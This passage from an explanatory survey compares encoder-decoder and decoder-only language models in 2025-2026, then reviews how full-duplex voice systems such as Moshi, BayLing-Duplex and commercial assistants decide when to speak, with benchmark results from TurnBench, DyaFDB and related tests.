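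Preference training also only partly answers Vinyals and Le's objection. In the 2022 method, people judged one answer at a time, so an answer earned no credit for anything it led to later. Training on whole conversations can give that credit, but the program then has to separate the model's words from everyone else's. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, for example, the user's words affect the model's state, but the training doesn't treat them as the model's choices.

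### Encoder-decoders in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, nearly all large language models were decoder-only. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity, with one network and one loss, and to every parameter contributing to writing text. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), two earlier Google projects, T5 and UL2, had found that encoder-decoders performed better, while a third, PaLM, found that the gap could shrink as decoder-only models grew.

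Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, suspected that the field had adopted decoder-only models mostly because OpenAI's GPT models had succeeded. To compare the two designs more carefully, they trained both from scratch on 1.6 trillion tokens, in sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models learned to predict every token, while the encoder-decoders learned to predict the second half of each passage from the first, and so had only half as many tokens to predict. The team then trained both kinds on a large collection of instructions with answers, computing the loss only on the answers.

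The table gives average scores over 13 tasks for the 8-billion-parameter models. "With examples" means that the model received a few solved problems before each question:

| Model | After general training | Same, with examples | After instructions | Same, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 20.0 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Decoder-only | 31.1 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Decoder-only, reading the input in both directions | – | – | 63.0 | 62.5 |

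The decoder-only model was far ahead after general training, but the encoder-decoder caught up once both had been trained on inputs paired with outputs. The decoder-only model scored highest when the team let it attend to the input in both directions during this second stage. Two-way attention thus mattered more to the scores than a separate encoder. The encoder-decoder was faster, however, because each token passes through only about half of the network.

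Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also examined the encoder-decoder's attention while it continued ordinary documents. The output tokens kept attending to the same few input tokens, much as Hu and colleagues had found for replies. Nearly constant attention therefore occurs outside conversation too, and it may be typical of any task in which the output continues the input rather than restating it.

In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, a related Google DeepMind paper, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) copied the weights of Gemma 2, a finished decoder-only model, into both an encoder and a decoder, then continued training. The resulting model, T5Gemma, has twice as many parameters as the original but needs about the same computation to answer a question. After instruction and preference training, the version made from two 2-billion-parameter models averaged 46.1 on a set of tests, compared with 39.0 for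 the original. For the 9-billion-parameter models, the scores were 64.5 and 59.6. A version with a 9-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder scored 50.6 and ran at about the speed of the original 2-billion-parameter model.

Additional training explains only part of the gain. When the team trained the small original on another 6 trillion tokens, its score rose to 48.6 on a different set of tests, meant for models without instruction training, but the encoder-decoder scored 49.7. Preventing the encoder from reading in both directions lowered the encoder-decoder's score on the instruction tests by 4.7 points, well over half of its advantage. Oddly, the encoder-decoders did worse than the originals on translation (59.9 versus 65.2 for the smaller models, and 71.1 versus 72.0 for the larger).

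The advantage is clearest on long inputs. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) adapted the newer Gemma 3 in the same way. Before instruction training, the largest encoder-decoder averaged 57.1 on long-text tests, against 50.7 for the original, but scored slightly lower on reasoning and factual questions (60.8 against 62.4). The T5Gemma 2 decoder computes a single set of attention weights over the encoder's vectors and its own earlier words, so giving more weight to the input leaves less for the unfinished output, as in the 2016 model of Mei and colleagues. None of these three comparisons had people converse with the models, so they provide little evidence about which design makes the better conversation partner.

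Efficiency is the other reason for renewed interest in encoder-decoders. In *Return of the Encoder*, Elfeki, Liu and Voegele (2025) tested models with up to 1 billion parameters on small devices. Encoder-decoders produced their first token after a 47% shorter wait than decoder-only models and had 4.7 times the throughput. A separate encoder also makes diffusion language models, which fill in a block of several tokens together, more efficient to train. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models need several times as much training computation as models that write one token at a time. With blocks of 32 tokens, a separate encoder reduced the multiple from 9.6 to 7.8.

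In September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an encoder-decoder model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network with 552 billion parameters, not counting an additional memory component. The lower 20 layers form the encoder and the upper 20 the decoder. Most input tokens pass only through the encoder, which activates 8 billion parameters, while each token the model writes activates 16 billion. Skipping the decoder for most input tokens roughly halves the computation when an AI agent reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 1,000. DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would send requests for its previous flagship, V4-Pro, to the new model until a larger successor was ready.

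Unlike the encoder in a translation model, this one reads only from left to right, so the system can still store and reuse the vectors for earlier turns. Every token the model writes also passes through the encoder, so the split between encoder and decoder doesn't separate the message from the reply. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) traces the design to decoder-decoder models, language models that had already split their layers into two groups to save computation.

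## Deciding when to speak, 2020 to 2026

A chat program starts its reply when the user sends a message. Sending it signals that the message is finished and that a reply is due, and nobody speaks while the program writes. The same conditions normally hold in translation, because the source sentence is complete and always needs a translation. Models trained on messages and replies were designed for these conditions, as were most models trained on transcripts. Smart Reply was a partial exception, since it estimated whether an email called for a short answer before suggesting one.

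A voice system receives continuous audio, with no "send" button to mark the end of the user's turn. Several times a second, it has to decide whether to start talking, keep quiet, stop talking, or say "mm-hm" and let the user go on. A model could not have learned to make these decisions from subtitles, which rarely mark who is speaking.

### How people time their turns

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how people take turns speaking without a chairperson. A turn is built from units such as a sentence, a clause or a single word, and listeners can usually tell in advance where a unit will end. At each such point, the speaker may already have chosen who talks next, for instance by asking someone a question. Otherwise anyone may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may continue. In "We could go on Friday,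 or on Saturday if you prefer", the turn could end after "Friday", depending partly on whether the listener starts speaking there.

Listeners have to anticipate these points. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in Turn-Taking and Its Implications for Processing Models of Language*, noted that the gap between speakers is typically about 200 milliseconds (ms), while preparing to say even a short phrase takes more than 600 ms. A listener who replies after 200 ms must therefore have started preparing at least 400 ms before the other person finished. An encoder-decoder instead reads the whole message before it begins to write.

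### Why waiting for silence fails

The simplest voice systems reply once the user has been silent for a fixed time. Suppose that a user who is booking a table stops for 0.8 seconds to think:

| Time | User | System that waits 0.5 seconds | System that waits 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | "Book us a table for Friday at" | Listens | Listens |
| 1.8 s | Pauses | Listens | Listens |
| 2.3 s | Is still thinking | Starts to reply | Listens |
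| 2.6 s | "half past seven" | Talks over the user | Listens |
| 3.4 s | Has finished | Has missed the time | Listens |
| 4.4 s | Is waiting | – | Starts to reply |

The short wait cuts the user off, and the long one leaves a silence about five times as long as the typical gap between people. No setting in between solves the problem, because pauses within a turn are often longer than gaps between turns. *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured both in recorded conversations. The median pause before the same speaker continued was 0.51 seconds, and the median gap before the other speaker started was 0.38 seconds, excluding changes of speaker where the two overlapped. A system that waited 0.51 seconds would interrupt the speaker in half of the pauses and still respond more slowly than people did in more than half of the changes without overlap.

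### Predicting the end of a turn

In the example, the words show that the user hasn't finished, because a request can't end with "Friday at". Ekstedt and Skantze's *TurnGPT* (2020), a language model, uses this kind of evidence. Its training text has a marker wherever the speaker changes, and the model predicts the marker as it would any other word. After each word the user says, the system can check the marker's probability, which should be very low after "at" and much higher after "half past seven". A chat model could make the same prediction but doesn't need to, because the software inserts the marker when the user presses "send".

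Words alone often don't show whether a speaker has finished. "Book us a table for Friday" is a complete request, but the user may be about to add a time. A listener can often tell from the pitch of the voice or a drawn-out last syllable.

Ekstedt and Skantze's next model, *Voice Activity Projection* (2022), or VAP, takes as input the audio of both speakers, recorded on separate channels. It predicts who will be talking during the next two seconds, which it divides into four intervals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. Each speaker is either talking or silent in each interval, which makes eight yes-or-no values and 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The model assigns each pattern a probability. The user's turn is probably ending if most of the probability is on patterns in which the user stays silent and the other speaker starts, and the user is probably just pausing if most of it is on patterns in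 which the user resumes. Nobody has to label the training data, because the recordings show who talked next.

TurnGPT and VAP only predict the timing, so a voice system still needs another program to produce the reply.

### Listening and speaking at the same time

*A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way for one language model to decide both when to speak and what to say. A speech recognizer sends it the user's words in 640 ms pieces, and the model can write special tokens that switch it between speaking and listening. But it receives only text, so it can't detect pitch or drawn-out syllables.

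A full-duplex model in the stricter sense works directly with two streams of sound. The earliest was dGSLM (2022), which has two linked transformers, one for each speaker, and was trained on 2,000 hours of telephone calls without any text. It generates pauses, overlaps and backchannels as part of the sound, but its replies made little sense. It was not built to talk with a live user, so Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) had to modify it before testing it in that role in *Full-Duplex-Bench*.

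Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, added a language model trained on text. A separate network called Mimi turns every 80 ms of sound into eight tokens, each from a list of 2,048. A choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so eight tokens at 12.5 steps a second come to 1,100 bits a second. At each step, Moshi receives eight tokens for the user's sound, then writes one text token and eight tokens for its own sound. If w_t is the text token at step t and a_t,1 to a_t,8 are the sound tokens, their probability is:

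p(w_t, a_t | past) = p(w_t | past) × p(a_t,1 | w_t, past) × … × p(a_t,8 | w_t, a_t,1, …, a_t,7, past)

"Past" stands for everything both speakers have said so far and Moshi's own earlier text. A large transformer computes the first factor, and a smaller one computes the other eight (*RetroThinker*, 2026). The text token serves as a plan for the sound, and the user never sees it.

The formula resembles the word-by-word product of an encoder-decoder, but the model has no finished message to condition on. Moshi has to produce output every 80 ms, even while the user is talking, so it also has to generate silence. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes that most of Moshi's text tokens are padding, partly because speech takes up many more steps than its words do. The model starts a reply, stops, or says "mm-hm" through ordinary next-token prediction, and *WavChat* (2024), a survey,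 points out that nothing in the model represents a turn.

Moshi has a response delay of 160 ms in theory and about 200 ms in practice, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). *The Silent Thought* (2026) argues that full-duplex models waste listening time by repeatedly generating the same silence token when they could be preparing a response.

### One language model and four extra tokens

Moshi needed a special architecture and millions of hours of speech. Fang, Guo and Feng (2026), in *BayLing-Duplex*, converted an existing turn-based speech model with 9 billion parameters, using 400,000 synthetic conversations and no new network parts. They arranged each conversation as one running sequence of 0.8-second blocks. A block has ten tokens of the user's speech, then five text tokens, then ten tokens of the model's speech. Four new tokens can appear in the text part to indicate that the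 model should stay silent, that a reply starts, that its text is complete but its speech is not, and that the whole reply is over.

The silence token is so common that it can dominate training. During a five-second question, the text part has about 31 silence tokens, followed by a single token that starts the reply. With equal weights in the loss, the model learned to stay silent too often, and started a reply within three seconds of the user's last word only 60.3% of the time. Fang and colleagues then multiplied the loss on silence tokens by 0.1 and the loss on tokens that start or end a reply by 10. In the example, this reduces the total weight of the silence tokens from 31 times that of the start token to about a third of it. The share of timely replies rose to 88.9%. Because silence is acceptable at almost any moment, it caused much the same trouble as "I don't know" had in 2015.

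A short second stage of training used pairs of conversations with the same words but different timing. It taught the model to prefer a reply after 0.8 seconds to one after two to five seconds, and to stop sooner when the user interrupted. The finished model did better than Moshi on every measure:

| Measure | Moshi | BayLing-Duplex |
|---|---|---|
| Started to reply within 3 seconds | 71.9% | 92.0% |
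| Stopped within 2 seconds when interrupted | 81.9% | 100% |
| Time it kept talking when interrupted | 2.07 s | 1.10 s |
| Quality of the reply (1 to 5, rated by GPT-4o) | 2.17 | 3.39 |
| Correct answers to 300 spoken questions | 21.0% | 46.0% |

Learning to time its replies reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. A turn-based version trained on the same data answered 45.3% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the full-duplex version before the second stage.

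The timing results are less impressive than they look. Three seconds is a very long gap in conversation, and the model cannot reply in less than 0.8 seconds because of its block length. The test voices were also synthetic and free of noise, like those in the training data. Fang and colleagues did not test backchannels or mid-sentence pauses, so a system that answered after every silence might have done just as well.

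### Fast replies and interrupted pauses

Lin and colleagues tested both situations by playing recordings of real conversations to four systems. In some clips the speaker paused for 0.4 to 1 second within a turn, when the system should keep quiet, and in others the speaker had finished. Freeze-Omni, one of the four, has a separate component that decides when to speak.

| System | Took over during a pause | Took over at the end of a turn | Average delay at the end |
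|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 93.5% | 97.5% | 0.35 s |
| Moshi | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 s |
| Gemini Live (Google) | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |

Moshi responds about as quickly as a person, but it spoke about as often during pauses within turns as at the ends of turns. Its speed therefore doesn't show that it detected when a turn had ended. Only Gemini Live clearly distinguished the two, and it took more than a second to reply.

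The other two tests covered backchannels and interruptions. During long stories, Moshi took the turn every time instead of just acknowledging the speaker. When a user interrupted, Moshi responded after 0.26 seconds, but GPT-4o rated the content of its answers only 0.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the much slower Freeze-Omni.

### Thirty hours of labelled conversation

TurnBench is a larger test based on 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. The 154 conversations are of six types: casual, argumentative, collaborative, instructional, narrative and task-oriented. Three people labelled the turns, interruptions and backchannels in each one.

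In TurnBench, when one speaker took over from another without interrupting, the new speaker started a median of 151 ms before the old one had finished. The usual estimate is a gap of 200 ms. The difference is probably because the actors mostly knew each other and some of the types of conversation encourage people to cut in. Speakers overlapped in 64% of turn changes in TurnBench, compared with 43% in Switchboard, an older collection of telephone calls.

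Jiang and colleagues ran 14 systems on these recordings. A system earned credit for a turn end if it reacted between 0.25 seconds before it and 3 seconds after, and a false alarm if it reacted to a pause. Many of the people's own early starts would probably fall outside that window. The table shows seven of the systems:

| System | Turn ends found | False alarms at pauses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
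| Loudness threshold | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

The two OpenAI settings show the same trade-off as the booking example. When the system relied on silence alone, it detected nearly every turn end but also reacted to more than half the pauses. When it also used the user's words, it hardly ever reacted to a pause but missed most of the turn ends. VAP had the best balance, although it still reacted about half a second later than people did. It had the advantage of training on 104 hours of similar conversations, while the commercial systems were tested unmodified. The delays for Gemini and Moshi also include the time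 they took to produce speech.

Moshi's result was the reverse of the earlier one. It took over at 94% of turn ends in short clips but at only 23% in conversations of about 12 minutes, because it gradually fell silent. The other speaker was a recording and kept talking, whereas a live partner might have asked whether Moshi was still there.

### "Yeah" or "Yeah, but"

A system also has to decide when to stop talking. A user's "yeah" may be a backchannel, which calls for no reaction, or the start of "yeah, but that's not what I asked". The two sound alike at first, so a system can tell them apart only by waiting to hear more.

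TurnBench measured this as well, counting a false alarm whenever a system treated a backchannel or a noise as an interruption. OpenAI's silence-only setting reacted after 184 ms and found 99.0% of the interruptions, but had false alarms on 45.8% of the other sounds. SmartTurn reacted after 159 ms and had false alarms on only 9.3%, but found just 10.7% of the interruptions. VAP found 94.5% with 10.7% false alarms, but took almost a second. The human actors also kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds when someone took the floor from them.

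Every system had a higher false-alarm rate in casual conversation than in arguments. For OpenAI's silence-only setting, the rates were 54% and 38%. Backchannels are more frequent in casual talk, so they may make up more of the harmless sounds there, and a clear "yeah" is easier to mistake for an interruption than a cough is. Casual speakers produced 5.2 backchannels a minute between them. If a user produced half of these and a voice assistant stopped for every second one, it would break off needlessly more than once a minute.

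### When the partner is a model too

A recording can't react to what a system does. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters by having full-duplex models talk to each other. It pairs each of three models, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, with itself and with the others. The benchmark, DyaFDB, has 7,560 one-minute conversations in which the models play roles such as doctor and patient, or two stallholders competing for customers.

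Kim and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in each behaviour came from the model and how much from its partner. Suppose that model A takes the turn at 80% of partner X's turn ends and 20% of partner Y's, while model B does so at 70% and 10%. The overall average is 45%, and the squared distances of the four rates from it add up to 0.37. The partners' averages are 75% and 15%, each 0.3 from the overall average, and account for 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 of this total. The models' averages are 50% and 40%, each 0.05 from the overall average, and account for 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. In this example, the partner therefore accounts for 97% of the variation and the model for 3%.

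The real shares were as follows. The last column covers effects that appear only when a certain model meets a certain partner, and the small remainder depends on the task:

| Behaviour | Model | Partner | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into the partner's pauses | 74% | 5% | 7% |
| Producing backchannels | 49% | 12% | 32% |
| Interrupting successfully | 29% | 49% | 5% |
| Taking the turn when the partner finishes | 19% | 65% | 12% |

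How readily a model starts speaking during a partner's pause thus depends mostly on the model, and a recording can measure it fairly well. Whether the model takes the turn when the partner finishes depends mostly on how the partner hands over. In the example, model A would score 80% with partner X and 20% with partner Y, but would rank above model B in both tests. For backchannels, even the ranking can change, because so much depends on which two models are paired. PersonaPlex produced far more backchannels with Raon-SpeechChat than in any other pairing.

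This fits Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's view that two people decide together when a turn ends, though some of the partner's measured influence may come from the team counting any silence of a second or more as the end of a turn. MiniCPM-o processes sound in pieces of about a second and decides once per piece whether to speak, so it may leave longer silences than the other models, and all three models took the turn far more often after MiniCPM-o spoke. The sample was also small, with three models and no human partners, although the pattern held when the team added a fourth model.

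The models also often failed to share information in time. In one task, each of the two speakers was given the reasons why two of five rehearsal rooms were unavailable, so together they could identify the free one. If both chose the same room at random, they would be right 20% of the time. The speech models succeeded between 5% and 35% of the time, depending on the pairing, and about half the pairs reached no decision. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, the language model inside two of the three speech models, succeeded 55% of the time in writing. They had a limit of 240 words instead of one minute, so the comparison is approximate, but the language model evidently did not cause the speech models' poor results.

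### Commercial voice systems in 2026

Many voice systems still use a separate component to decide when to speak. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which most entries combined a small turn-taking module with a program that wrote the replies. The organizers also tested Google's Gemini 2.5, which scored 79.8 out of 100 for responding to interruptions but only 36.5 for ignoring what it should ignore, such as backchannels, pauses and remarks to someone else in the room. The winning entry scored 79.3 and 72.2.

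Replying quickly isn't always right, either. In *DUPLEXGEN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people read unfinished utterances piece by piece and chose what an assistant should do at each point. They wanted it to give more backchannels in tutoring, planning and interviews, and to take the floor more often in negotiation, persuasion and social chat.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, built a test around what the speaker wants. People replied within a second 78% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but only 12% of the time when the question needed thought and 7% when it was rhetorical. In both of the latter cases, Moshi replied within a second at least 95% of the time, and the most cautious systems did so 62 to 76% of the time. People also placed 63% of invited backchannels while the other person was still talking, compared with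 14% for PersonaPlex and less than 6% for every other system.

The best of the 11 systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, and people scored 0.86. The score rewards timing that resembles people's, so people were bound to do well on it. But it also had a correlation of 0.81 with judges' ratings, compared with 0.46 for a score based on fixed time limits. Setting Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to think longer raised its median wait from 0.31 to 0.74 seconds. It fell from first place to seventh under the fixed limits, but did at least as well on the new score.

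In April 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance introduced Seeduplex, a full-duplex successor to the turn-based speech model behind its assistant Doubao. In *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026), ByteDance Seed promises more natural conversation from a model that listens while it speaks. None of the benchmarks above included Seeduplex.
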